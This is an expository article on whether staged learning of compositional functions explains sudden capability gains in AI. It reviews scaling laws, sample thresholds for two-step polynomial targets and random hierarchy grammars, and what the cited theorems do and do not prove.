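# Does staged learning of compositional functions explain sudden gains in AI capability?

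## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers score it by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Larger models with more training text reach a lower loss, and the fall is regular enough to forecast. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) forecast the final loss of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to within 0.3% of the true value. The forecast used much smaller models and the first three of the large model's 95 saved checkpoints. Microsoft's fitted formula for this family of models gives a final loss of 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10²²)^(−0.177), where C is the number of arithmetic operations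 in training. Under that formula, every tenfold increase in C removes about a third of the loss above 0.696, and the loss doesn't drop suddenly at any model size.

Single abilities can behave very differently. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of language models from OpenAI. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models seem to lack it and larger ones have it. Some regard the suddenness as an artefact of the scoring, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises the dispute.

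The two observations are compatible because, as Ganguli and colleagues note, any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. Suppose that sums make up one prediction in 100,000. If the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to nearly 100%, its loss on those predictions falls by about 4.6, but its average loss falls by less than 0.00005. A skill can therefore appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly, but this does not explain why the skill would appear suddenly.

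Staged learning is one proposed explanation. In some tasks, the answer depends on the input only through certain intermediate results. Until a network has learned a usable version of those results, more examples of the final answer bring almost no visible improvement. After that, it learns the rest easily. Accuracy on the final answers therefore stays low for a long time, then rises quickly once there is enough data to learn the intermediate results.

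### The basic ideas, with one example

A training set is a collection of examples, each an input with its correct answer, or label. Test error is the error on new examples from the same source. A learner that has only memorised the training set can have no training error, meaning no error on that set, and still have high test error. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a learner that only memorised their sums would need to see nearly all of them to have low test error.

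Schoolchildren do better by working in steps. To add 487 and 356, they first add each column separately, which gives 7, 13 and 13. Then they carry. The final 13 becomes a 3 with 1 to carry, the middle 13 becomes a 4 with 1 to carry, and the 7 becomes an 8, which gives 843. Carrying uses only the three column sums, not the original digits. That makes addition a compositional function, a function computed in steps where later steps use only the results of earlier ones. A learner that knew about the two steps would have to store 100 column sums and the totals for 6,137 possible triples of column sums, or about 6,200 facts instead of 810,000. But the training set contains only totals, so the learner isn't told that column sums exist.

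*Learning Functions* (Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio, 2016) uses a more general example, a function of eight variables structured as a binary tree. Four small functions each take two of the inputs, two more each combine two of those results, and a final function combines the last two outputs.

A neural network also computes in steps. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A shallow network has one hidden layer and a deep network has several. Theorists usually count the output layer too, so a "two-layer" network is shallow and a "three-layer" network is the smallest deep one. The intermediate representation is the network's encoding, in its hidden layers, of the results of earlier steps. For addition, this can be any pattern of activity from which later layers can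 recover the column sums, and it need not look like 7, 13, 13.

Kernel methods are the usual standard of comparison. A kernel method starts from a list of features fixed before any labels are used, and it learns only how much weight to give each feature. With 100 inputs, a list of every product of two inputs has 5,050 features, and a list of every product of four has 4,421,275. If the target is a polynomial of degree four, the method has to determine weights on the longer list, even when the polynomial is one simple quadratic step applied to the result of another. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, describe this as a fundamental limitation: the difficulty for a kernel method depends on the target's overall degree, and the method can't use the compositional structure to reduce it. "Shallow learner" can mean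 either a kernel method or a two-layer network, but a two-layer network can adjust its features during training.

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Theorists often write the size of the training set as n = d^α, where d is the input dimension (the number of values in each input) and α is the sample exponent. For d = 100, an exponent of 2 means 10,000 examples and an exponent of 4 means 100 million. The threshold of a feature or skill is the amount of data around which it becomes learnable.

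A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. Mhaskar and colleagues proved a result about representation. For tree-shaped functions of eight variables that satisfy only a basic smoothness condition, halving the guaranteed error multiplies the size of a shallow network by about 256 and that of a matching deep network by about 4. Their theorem counts parameters, but it doesn't establish how many examples training would need or whether training would find the right parameters. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) gives a condition for learning: each intermediate step must leave a simple statistical trace in the labels. Addition meets this condition in part, because the last digit of the total depends only on the last column. The intermediate steps of some other targets leave no such trace, so the existence of a two-step solution does little to help a network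 learn them.

Layer-wise training finishes the layers one after another, each on top of the completed ones below. This builds the stages in by design, which makes proofs easier. Real networks undergo joint training, in which backpropagation, the standard method for tracing an error back to the parameters that contributed to it, updates all layers together. Stages may still arise, but the procedure does not impose them. Joint training can also repair early steps of the computation late in training. If a lower layer has the column sums slightly wrong, the errors in the totals can push it towards better ones. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) analyses this kind of repair. Layer-wise training rules it out because the lower layer is already frozen, so a proof about layer-wise training does not carry over to joint training without further argument.

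### Four different horizontal axes

A "sudden" gain is a steep rise in a curve that plots capability against some other quantity. Four quantities are commonly used for the horizontal axis: the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the number of parameters, and compute, which is the total arithmetic done in training. Theorems about staged learning mostly concern the number of training examples. They describe how good a result a training procedure can produce from a training set of a given size.

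Reports on large models mix all four axes. Bu and colleagues use the usual estimate of compute, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and doubling both quantities quadruples the compute. When a model reads its text only once, each additional training step also brings new examples, so the number of steps and the number of examples grow together. Small laboratory experiments can separate the two by training on a fixed set of examples many times.

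Ordering models by one quantity can mislead. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Both used the same compute, but Gopher had a quarter of the data. A plot of performance against parameters alone would seem to show that performance falls as models grow.

An onset, the observed rise of a skill from chance level, can also have a different cause on each axis. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) present a simplified model in which skills appear suddenly with training time, data and model size. *Position* (2025), a later position paper on such models, explains why. Each skill grows along an S-shaped curve over training time. A skill becomes available on the data axis once the training set contains an example of it, and on the model-size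 axis once the model is large enough to include the function for it. None of these causes involves an intermediate step.

The GPT-3 addition figures compare models with different numbers of parameters. A theorem about the number of examples can predict that curve only with an added assumption, for instance that larger models extract more from the same data. Studies that follow a single model through training avoid part of the problem. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined saved checkpoints from five sizes of Pythia, a suite of language models, with ten random seeds at each size. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random starting weights and often the order of its data. Each of their curves follows a model of fixed size over training steps, though the amount of data still rises with the number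 of steps.

### Saving, staging and sharpness

Discussions of depth often conflate three separate claims: that depth reduces the data needed, that learning happens in stages, and that improvement begins abruptly. Small examples show that each can be true without the others.

If a shallow network's test error after n training examples were n^(−1/8) and a deep network's were n^(−1/2), the shallow network would need 100 million examples to reach an error of 0.1, and the deep one would need 100. Mhaskar and colleagues obtain these powers for network size in the eight-variable case; here they are applied to data as an illustration. Both error curves would still fall smoothly, and neither would require the network to learn one part of the task before another.

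A staircase function, in which complicated terms build on simpler ones, illustrates staging. One example is the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where there are 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 at random. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) mentions this class of functions as a candidate for what deep networks learn step by step. A program can find x₁ from its correlation with the target. It then has to test only 99 partners for x₁, instead of the 4,950 pairs in a blind search, and then 98 candidates for the third variable, instead of 161,700 triples. Each step reduces the search needed for the next, so this is staging in the full sense, and it doesn't depend on depth because the program has no layers. The onset doesn't have to be sharp either. Here the squared error drops from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, but with twenty terms of equal size each stage would remove only a twentieth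 of the error, and the overall decline would look gradual.

If the label is only the last term, x₁x₂x₃, no single input or pair of inputs correlates with it, so there is no simpler part to learn first. Suppose a program lists all 161,700 triples, eliminates every one that conflicts with an example, and chooses at random among the rest. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong triples. After ten examples, about 158 wrong triples remain and accuracy on new inputs is about 50%, which is chance. After twenty examples, accuracy is about 96%. Accuracy therefore rises abruptly without stages or depth.

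A sudden rise in a test score is therefore weak evidence of staging. Staging can explain such a rise only if the early stages leave the score nearly unchanged, which depends on the task and the scoring method.

### What an explanation would have to predict

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) treats emergence as a hypothesis that needs a stated scale, set of questions and measure of success. Zhao argues that a good theory should give the threshold's location, the transition's width, and the hidden progress that comes before the visible jump.

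To test the explanation, researchers have to derive the threshold's location from the structure of the task before they look at the performance curve, because a threshold read off the curve afterwards tests nothing. This is possible in a polynomial model, where the theorist chooses the dimension and the degree. There is no agreed value of either for addition in a language model, let alone for writing a working program.

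How wide a transition looks depends on the size of the problem and on how many models are measured. In the search for x₁x₂x₃ among 100 inputs, accuracy covers the middle 80% of its rise between about 14 and 20 examples. With 10,000 inputs, it does so between about 34 and 40, which is still about six examples wide but much narrower in proportion to the data already used. Many theorems describe the limit of very large d, where this kind of transition becomes a vertical step, but in any finite network it has a slope. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a smooth but steep curve can also look like a break when only five models are measured across many orders of magnitude. GPT-3's scores of 8% and 80% on addition, for example, come from models that differ thirteenfold in size.

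Staging differs most clearly from rival explanations in what it predicts before the onset. If a network learned column sums first and carrying later, it would for a time write down column sums without carrying. It would then get about 30% of three-digit sums right, those in which neither of the last two columns adds up to more than 9. A staged account of addition along these lines therefore predicts a plateau, or at least a bend, in accuracy near 30%, with errors caused by the failure to carry. It also predicts that the column sums should be recoverable from the hidden layers before the totals are right, and that supplying them to the network should bring the onset forward.

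## Theory: sample thresholds for targets built from two polynomial steps

A staged account of school addition predicts where accuracy should plateau, but not how many training examples a network needs to learn the column sums. Theorists can calculate this number for artificial targets whose steps they choose. The inputs are usually Gaussian, meaning that each of the d input values is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Unlike text or the sentences of a random grammar, such inputs have no structure, so all the difficulty comes from the target.

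Gaussian inputs also give "degree" an exact meaning. Hermite polynomials, such as z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard normal, and so are their products when there are many independent inputs. A target therefore splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If a learner fits some parts perfectly and misses the others entirely, its squared error is the combined variance of the parts it misses.

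The thresholds come from counting unknowns. Each example supplies one equation, so a learner that has to determine N numbers needs about N examples. For a kernel method, the unknowns are the weights on its fixed list of features. With d inputs, there are about d^k/k! distinct products of k inputs. A theorem by Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2022), which *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) uses as its baseline, confirms that the number of examples needed grows as d^k. With n = d^κ examples, a kernel method learns only the parts of the target up to degree κ. The theorem also covers random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. The number of features limits what these models can learn in the same way as the number of examples. Both methods therefore need about d^3 examples to learn a cubic function,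 even one that depends on only a few hidden directions.

### From many inputs to a few projections to one number

Dandi and colleagues designed a family of targets in which a learner can do much better than this. Their main example is

y = tanh( a · P(Wx) / √(d^ε) ).

The matrix W turns the d inputs into d^ε weighted sums, or projections, where ε is between 0 and 1. A polynomial P of degree k acts on each projection separately, and the weights in the vector a combine the results into a single number, h. Dividing by √(d^ε) keeps h at a similar size regardless of the number of projections. The function tanh then maps h to a value between −1 and 1. With d = 100 and ε = 1/2, the 100 inputs become ten projections and then one number.

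W has d^ε rows with d entries each, so it contains d^(1+ε) unknowns. Once a learner has the projections, it must fit h, a polynomial of degree k in only d^ε variables, which has about d^(kε) unknowns. After that, it only has to fit a curve in one variable, and the number of examples this takes hardly grows with d. Counting unknowns thus gives two sample thresholds, d^(1+ε) for the projections and d^(kε) for h. If the second is smaller, both the projections and h become learnable at d^(1+ε), because h can't be learned before the projections.

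Dandi and colleagues work out the case where ε is 1/2 and P is the sum of the second and third Hermite polynomials, so k is 3. Both thresholds are then d^1.5, or 1,000 examples for d = 100. A three-layer network can use its first hidden layer for the projections and its second for h, so it should learn the whole function with about this many examples.

A two-layer network can also find the projections with d^1.5 examples, but it has no second hidden layer to build h, so its output layer has to fit y directly as a function of the projections. That makes it a random-feature model again, now with √d inputs instead of d. With d^1.5 = (√d)³ examples, it can fit everything up to degree three in the projections. The next part of the target has degree six, because tanh has no quadratic term and its cubic term multiplies at least three quadratic pieces. Fitting that part takes (√d)⁶ = d³ examples.

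| Learner | First improvement over a constant guess | What it has learned by then | Next improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | d² (10,000 examples for d = 100) | Quadratic part in the inputs | Cubic part, at d³ (1 million) |
| Two-layer network | d^1.5 (1,000) | Parts up to degree three in the projections | Degree-six part, at d³ (1 million) |
| Three-layer network | d^1.5 (1,000) | The whole function | None left |

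The numbers of examples in the table are scales: they ignore constant factors, which can be large at d = 100.

Counting unknowns also works only if gradient descent can readily find them from the labels. It can find W here because P includes the second Hermite polynomial, which makes the label correlate with the squares of the projections. If P consisted of only the third Hermite polynomial, W would have just as many entries, but gradient descent that uses each example only once would need far more data to find them. The input distribution also matters, because a high-degree polynomial can be close to zero on nearly all inputs and enormous on a few, in which case most examples provide little information about it. Dandi and colleagues rule this out using a property of Gaussian inputs called hypercontractivity.

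Their main theorem proves the two thresholds for a three-layer network trained one layer at a time. First, the network takes a small number of gradient steps on its first layer, each with a new batch of slightly more than d^(1+ε) examples. Every neuron in that layer then computes a random mixture of the true projections, with an error that vanishes as d grows. The second layer then takes one large step on slightly more than d^(kε) examples, after which its neurons respond to a constant multiple of h. Finally, a linear regression on these neurons' outputs fits the target.

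Before taking the single step on the second layer, Dandi and colleagues correct the gradient for correlations among the first layer's neurons, a procedure called preconditioning. They note that without it, the second threshold would rise to d^(2kε), which in the worked case means a million examples instead of 1,000. The threshold therefore depends on the training method as well as the target's structure.

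The worked case also doesn't meet two of the theorem's conditions. The theorem sets every weight in a to 1 and requires an outer function with no Hermite components of orders 2 to k, but tanh has a third-order component. Dandi and colleagues regard the second condition as technical and think a longer proof could remove it. Support for the worked case itself comes from simulations.

In those simulations, a kernel method with quadratic features did no better than a constant guess until it had about d²/2 examples, the number of its features. Its error then remained above that of the best quadratic approximation. The two-layer network began to improve near d^1.5 examples, but its error stayed above that of the best quartic approximation, the predicted limit for d² examples. Three-layer networks also began to improve near d^1.5, but their error fell below the two-layer limit. This happened both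 with joint training and with a looser form of the layer-wise training that the theorem prescribes.

Dandi and colleagues also measured how closely the first layer matched W and the second layer matched h. With d^1.2 examples, both matches stayed at chance level throughout training, while with d² examples both rose well above it. The drop in error therefore accompanied the recovery of the intermediate results. But the two thresholds coincide in this example, so the experiment can't show that a network needs less data to learn the projections than to learn h.

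### When the hidden features are themselves polynomials

The projections in these targets are linear, so the only polynomial feature to discover is h. Earlier proofs for three-layer networks had the same limitation. Nichani, Wang and their co-authors studied targets that apply an outer function to one quadratic feature of the inputs, and reduced the number of examples needed from about d⁴ to about d². Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to several features.

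Tabanelli and colleagues let the number of features grow with d. The first step of their target computes d^ε hidden features, each a degree-k polynomial in all the inputs with random coefficients. The second step combines these features into a single number using a random quadratic function, and a readout function maps that number to the label. If the first step is also quadratic and the readout leaves the number unchanged, the label is a degree-four polynomial in the inputs.

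With d = 100, k = 2 and ε = 1/2, there are ten hidden features. Each is a weighted sum of 5,050 products, so the first step has 50,500 unknown coefficients. The second step combines the ten features in pairs and has only 55. The first step needs on the order of d^(2+ε) = d^2.5 = 100,000 examples, and the second needs on the order of d^(2ε) = d = 100. The total is about 100,000 because both steps use the same examples. A kernel method needs about d⁴ = 100 million. If the readout is a polynomial of degree p, the kernel method's requirement rises to d^(4p), while the staged requirement stays at d^2.5. Tabanelli and colleagues report that the guarantee of Fu and colleagues for this kind of target requires d⁴ + d^(εp) examples, which also avoids the steep growth with p but is no better than the kernel method when p is 1.

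The factor of 1,000 between 100 million and 100,000 overstates the gap at this size. The kernel method's list contains 4,421,275 products of four inputs and the first step has 50,500 coefficients, a ratio of about 88. Constant factors like these don't affect the exponents, but they do affect predictions of the threshold for a network of a given size.

### The algorithm

Tabanelli and colleagues use a sequence of matrix calculations that recovers one layer at a time, instead of training a network by gradient descent. The calculations rely on eigenvectors, the directions in which a matrix only stretches or flips a vector, and eigenvalues, the factors by which it does so.

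1. For every example, compute all Hermite features of degree k and arrange them in a vector φ. Do this for each k up to a chosen maximum. For k = 2 and d = 100, the vector has 5,050 entries.
2. For each k, form the label-weighted moment matrix C = (1/n) Σ y(φφᵀ − I)/√2, where the sum runs over the n examples and I is the identity matrix. Each entry shows how strongly the label goes along with the product of two features.
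3. Choose the smallest k for which a few eigenvalues stand clearly apart from the rest. The number of these outliers is the estimated number of hidden features.
4. Use the eigenvectors of the outliers as coefficients to compute the hidden features. Each example now has ten numbers instead of 5,050.
5. Form the same kind of matrix from the ten recovered features. This 10 × 10 matrix is already an estimate of the coefficients of the second step, up to a constant factor, and it reduces each example to a single number.
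6. Fit the labels as a function of that number with a one-dimensional kernel method.

A small example shows why weighting by the label helps. Let u and v be independent hidden features, each with a standard normal distribution, and let the label be their product, y = uv. The plain average of uv is zero, so without labels nothing distinguishes this pair from any other. The label-weighted average, y × uv, is the average of u²v², which is 1, while the weighted average for a pair of features unrelated to the label is still zero. The matrix of weighted averages for u and v has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and its eigenvectors are the sum and difference of u and v.

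The method would therefore recover u + v and u − v rather than u and v. The next step can work with either pair, because uv = [(u + v)² − (u − v)²]/4. In general, the method can recover the hidden features only up to a rotation. It ranks eigenvalues by absolute size because, as the example shows, a negative eigenvalue is as informative as a positive one.

The same matrix gives a second derivation of the threshold. The label's variance is spread over all d^ε hidden features, so each one contributes an eigenvalue of only about 1/√(d^ε). Averaging over n examples leaves noise with eigenvalues of about √(d^k/n). The feature eigenvalues exceed the noise when n exceeds d^(k+ε), the same scale that counting coefficients gave. For example, with d = 100, k = 2 and ten hidden features, each feature's eigenvalue is about 0.32, while the noise is about 1 with 10,000 examples, 0.32 with 100,000 and 0.1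 with a million.

Below that scale, the largest eigenvalues come from noise, so the features that the algorithm computes from them are close to random. This is a clear example of staged learning, because the algorithm cannot learn the second step until it has enough data for the first, even though 100 examples would be enough for the second step if the true features were available.

The calculation has some connection to ordinary training. Tabanelli and colleagues show that when a matching network starts from very small weights, the leading term in the gradient of its first layer contains the same matrix C, so early gradient steps should amplify the same eigenvectors. A rigorous link between the calculation and ordinary training is still missing, and the network in this comparison starts from ready-made Hermite features of the inputs.

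### What the theorems cover

Tabanelli and colleagues prove two theorems about this algorithm. Both assume random coefficients in the two steps and a readout with a linear component and bounded slope. They also require 0 < ε < 1/3, although the paper's introductory summary gives the upper limit as 1/2.

Theorem 3.1 concerns the first matrix. Let A₁ hold the true coefficients of the first step, one hidden feature per row, and let A₂ hold those of the second. The theorem compares A₁CA₁ᵀ, which is the part of C that lies along the true hidden features, with a constant multiple of A₂. After rescaling so that the signal has a size of about 1, and up to logarithmic factors, the difference is at most

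√(d^k d₁/n) + d₁^(3/2)/√d + 1/√d₁,

where d₁ = d^ε is the number of hidden features. The first term is the sampling noise, and it vanishes once n is well above d^(k+ε). The second measures how far the hidden features are from being exactly Gaussian. It vanishes only if d₁³ is much smaller than d, hence the limit of 1/3.

This result is weaker than recovery, because the algorithm doesn't know A₁. The theorem guarantees that someone who already had the true features would see the second step's coefficients in the matrix, but not that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues point to those features. The proof bounds the sampling noise in every direction, but it doesn't rule out that the matrix, averaged over unlimited data, has large eigenvalues in other directions. Tabanelli and colleagues conjecture that it doesn't, and that the leading eigenvectors recover the space spanned by the true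 features.

Theorem 3.2 covers the second matrix and assumes that the algorithm has the true first-layer features instead of its own estimates. Under that assumption, about d^(2ε) examples are enough to estimate the coefficients of the second step. The corresponding bound for estimated features depends on the same conjecture. The overall threshold of d^(k+ε) for learning the target from examples is therefore a prediction, though important parts of it are proved.

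The proof does not cover the case with 100 inputs and ten hidden features. Here ε is 1/2, and the second error term, ignoring logarithmic factors, is about 3.2, which is larger than the signal. With ten hidden features, that term would become small only with far more than 1,000 inputs.

For ε = 1/2, the evidence is numerical. Tabanelli and colleagues ran the full algorithm with up to 120 inputs. Near n = d^2.5, the error on new examples dropped and the computed features began to match the true ones. The same happened with tanh as the readout and with a centred version of ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

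Constant factors mattered in further experiments that used cubic features in the first step, with 50 to 70 inputs. For d = 70 inputs, the simple formula d^3.5 predicts a threshold of about 2.9 million examples, while an exact count of the cubic features gives about 500,000. The observed transitions were close to the thresholds from the exact count.

### A second claim of proof

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (September 2026) uses the same target and appears to go further. The main text states that the method "provably recovers the hidden representation" at the scale d^(k+ε), and Appendix F gives a theorem for quadratic features and ε < 1/2. The method replaces the explicit Hermite features with the outputs of a wide layer with random weights, so it relies less on knowing in advance how the target was built.

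The theorem in the appendix, however, bounds the same kind of quantity as Theorem 3.1. It shows that the new matrix, when projected onto the true hidden features, approaches A₂. It doesn't cover the eigenvectors that the algorithm selects, so "recovers" overstates the result.

The ranges of ε differ because the proof in Appendix F quotes Theorem 3.1 with an error term of d₁/√d, which vanishes for ε < 1/2, while Tabanelli and colleagues state that term as d₁^(3/2)/√d. With this larger term, the proof also works only for ε < 1/3. Simulations in the same paper, like those of Tabanelli and colleagues, use ε = 1/2. With 80 to 140 inputs, the error fell and the match with the true features rose near d^2.5 samples, so the prediction holds up numerically even without the explicit Hermite features.

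### Limits on shallow learners

Showing that depth saves data requires an upper bound on the samples the deep learner needs and a lower bound on the samples the shallow learner needs. The lower bound is proven for kernel methods and random-feature models, so the comparison with d⁴ lacks only a proof of the upper bound, because the deep learner's full recovery is a conjecture. For the targets of Dandi and colleagues, both bounds are proven under the conditions of their main theorem.

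No such theorem supports the limits given here for two-layer networks with a trained first layer. Dandi and colleagues argue heuristically that finding W takes at least as many examples as W has entries, and that the trained first layer contains only random mixtures of the projections, so the output layer behaves like a random-feature model. Further training could in principle adapt the first layer better to the target. The simulated two-layer networks stayed above the predicted error, which is evidence about the training procedure used but doesn't rule out a better one.

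Tabanelli and colleagues describe their result as a separation between two-layer and three-layer learning, but their calculation uses a kernel method as the shallow learner. The 100-million-example figure therefore applies to that method, not to every two-layer network.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* adds an informal argument about learners that recover the first hidden features and then stop. Such a learner has to fit the label directly as a function of d^ε variables. With a linear readout, this doesn't increase the amount of data needed, because the remaining function is quadratic and needs only about d^(2ε) examples. With a cubic readout, the remaining function has degree six in the hidden features, so for ε = 1/2 fitting it would take about d³ examples, more than the d^2.5 needed to recover the features. In this family of targets, a second stage of feature learning therefore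 reduces the total data needed only if the readout is sufficiently nonlinear.

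## Theory: learning a random grammar level by level

The polynomial targets have only a few steps, and their inputs are lists of independent numbers. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* to study deeper compositional functions. The model is an artificial grammar with rules drawn at random. To generate an input, a rule replaces a class label with s symbols, and further rules replace each of these with s symbols from the next vocabulary. After L rounds, the input is a string of s^L symbols. Each symbol has m equally likely rules, so it can expand in m equivalent ways, called synonyms. Two different symbols never share an expansion, so the string always determines the label.

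The network receives only strings and labels. Its task is a compositional function because the network can find the label by replacing each group of s symbols with the group's parent, then repeating this on the parents.

In a grammar with eight classes, eight symbols in each vocabulary (v = 8), eight rules per symbol (m = 8), expansions into pairs (s = 2) and three levels (L = 3), each input has eight symbols. The rules divide the 64 possible pairs at each level among eight parents. To classify an input, one looks up the parents of its four pairs, then the parents of the two pairs they form, and finally the label of the last pair. Three lists of 64 pairs with their parents therefore specify the whole grammar.

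Every string of eight symbols is a legal input, so a learner that only memorised inputs would have to memorise 8⁸ = 16,777,216 strings. Cagnetta and colleagues predict that a deep network needs about n_c·m^L examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. If d now stands for the number of symbols in an input, m^L equals d³ for these values of m and s, so the sample exponent is 3. Adding a fourth level doubles the input length and multiplies the data needed by eight, but squares the number of possible strings.

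### How counting reveals the hidden symbols

The label depends on a pair of input symbols only through the pair's parent. If the pairs 2–7 and 5–1 have the same parent, the eight labels occur in exactly the same proportions among inputs that begin with 2–7 as among inputs that begin with 5–1. Pairs with different parents almost always have different proportions. A learner can therefore group synonyms by counting labels, without seeing the parents.

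The number of examples this takes depends on how much the proportions differ. From any one label, three successive choices among eight rules give 512 paths to the first pair of the input, an average of eight for each of the 64 pairs. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about √8, or 35% of the average, and learning relies on this variation.

The noise comes from the finite training set. With 4,096 examples, each combination of a label and a first pair occurs eight times on average, so the sampling error is also about 35%. With 400 examples, the error is over 100% and hides the signal. With 40,000, it is about 11%. In general, the signal and the noise are equal when m^L/(mv) = n/(n_c·mv), where n is the number of examples. The vocabulary size cancels, leaving n = n_c·m^L.

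Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that receives only one pair from each input. Its first gradient step changes each neuron's response to a pair by an amount that depends only on how often the pair occurred with each label. Once the counts are accurate, synonyms produce the same response. Cagnetta and colleagues also estimated that a clustering program that compared all eight label proportions at once would need only √n_c·m^L examples, or about 1,450 instead of 4,096. They left open whether ordinary training can match that.

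After a learner has merged the synonyms at the bottom level, the next pairs are one rule closer to the label, so by the same argument they require only n_c·m² = 512 examples. Because the bottom level needs the most examples, a training set large enough for it is more than large enough for the levels above, and the whole task has one threshold.

### Measurements on trained networks

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the prediction with joint training. They used convolutional networks with L + 1 layers, which apply the same weights to every group of neighbouring symbols. Test error fell along an S-shaped curve as the training set grew. They defined the threshold as the smallest training set that brought the error below a tenth of the error from guessing, or 8.75% for eight classes. The thresholds followed n_c·m^L over a range of values of m, n_c and L, and didn't depend on v. Deep networks without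 the convolutional structure gave similar results.

Two-layer networks did much worse than deep ones, needing a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs even to bring the error 30% below guessing. This experiment used only two levels. With eight symbols, two levels give 4,096 possible inputs, and the threshold for deep networks is 512 examples. The far larger gap at three levels, between 16.8 million and 4,096, is extrapolated from that result.

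Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples in the "lazy" regime, where hidden features barely change during training, even when their architecture matched the grammar. Ordinary deep networks needed exponentially many too when Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that left pairs uncorrelated with the label. In some of these tests, the error stayed close to that of guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. This is strong evidence that the networks depend on the correlations in the counting argument.

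Cagnetta and colleagues also replaced all the pairs at one level with random synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. This ratio is near 1 if the layer still distinguishes synonyms and near 0 if it has merged them. In the example with a predicted threshold of 4,096, the second layer and those above it merged the synonyms at the bottom level, the third layer and those above it merged the synonyms at the next level, and so on. All of these changes occurred at about the same training set size, where the test error also fell.

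The hidden layers therefore recover the intermediate results, but the error curve drops only once. Each measurement comes from a network that has finished training, so the test doesn't show whether the levels appeared one after another during training.

Cagnetta and colleagues also applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, the formula predicts roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This match is weak support for the formula because the range is wide and they chose the numbers of levels and synonyms as reasonable values, without measuring them from the photographs.

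### A proof for layer-wise training

Until 2026, the evidence for the threshold was the counting argument and these experiments. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) then proved that a convolutional network trained layer by layer can learn such grammars from about m^L examples. The network has one layer per level and is built to divide its input into groups of the right length, s, but it is not given the rules.

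Training starts with the bottom layer, which takes only the first pair of each input, converts it into fixed random features, and uses linear regression to predict the class label from them. One pair can't determine the label, so the best possible output is the probability of each label given that pair. These probabilities are the same for all synonyms, so they can stand in for the hidden parent. The trained layer then converts every pair in the input the same way, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the results. At the top level, only one pair remains, and it determines the label.

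Ren and colleagues give three conditions under which this approach should work for compositional functions in general.

- **The output correlates with the lower parts.** Otherwise the bottom layer would have nothing to learn from while the layers above are untrained. In the grammar, pairs with different parents must lead to measurably different label probabilities.
- **The signal is clean.** A lower layer that fits the label must not absorb parts of the target that belong to higher levels, because layer-wise training can't undo the mistake later. The grammar meets this condition because, for a given pair, the remaining variation in a layer's input is independent of the label.
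- **The lower features are identifiable, at least weakly.** Fitting the label must produce features that the next layer can use. They don't have to be the original hidden symbols, and in the grammar the label probabilities are enough.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Ren and colleagues point out that the targets in *Backward Feature Correction* meet the first and third conditions but not the second.

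The number of examples needed for each layer falls by a factor of m from each level to the one above. With m = 8 and three levels, the bottom layer uses 88% of the total. The full bound multiplies m^L by other factors, including v²m²sL. In the small example, these factors raise 512 to about 12.6 million, before logarithms and constants, when there are only 16.8 million possible inputs. The theorem therefore describes how the number of examples needed grows for large grammars and doesn't confirm the figure of 4,096. Ren and colleagues verified its main assumption for random rules when m, v and s grow roughly as the logarithm of the input length.

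The proof covers only deep networks. The matching claim that a shallow network needs about m^(s^L) examples, or 8⁸ in the small example, remained a conjecture in their paper.

### When the intermediate labels are supplied

Ren and colleagues' network has to infer every intermediate result from the final label. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, studied learning with more supervision, where each training example comes with all the labels that apply to it, from simple to complex. A photograph might have the labels "curved line", "wheel" and "car". The learner isn't told which labels build on which. Each of the simplest labels is the sign of a low-degree polynomial of the input, and each more complex label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial of simpler labels.

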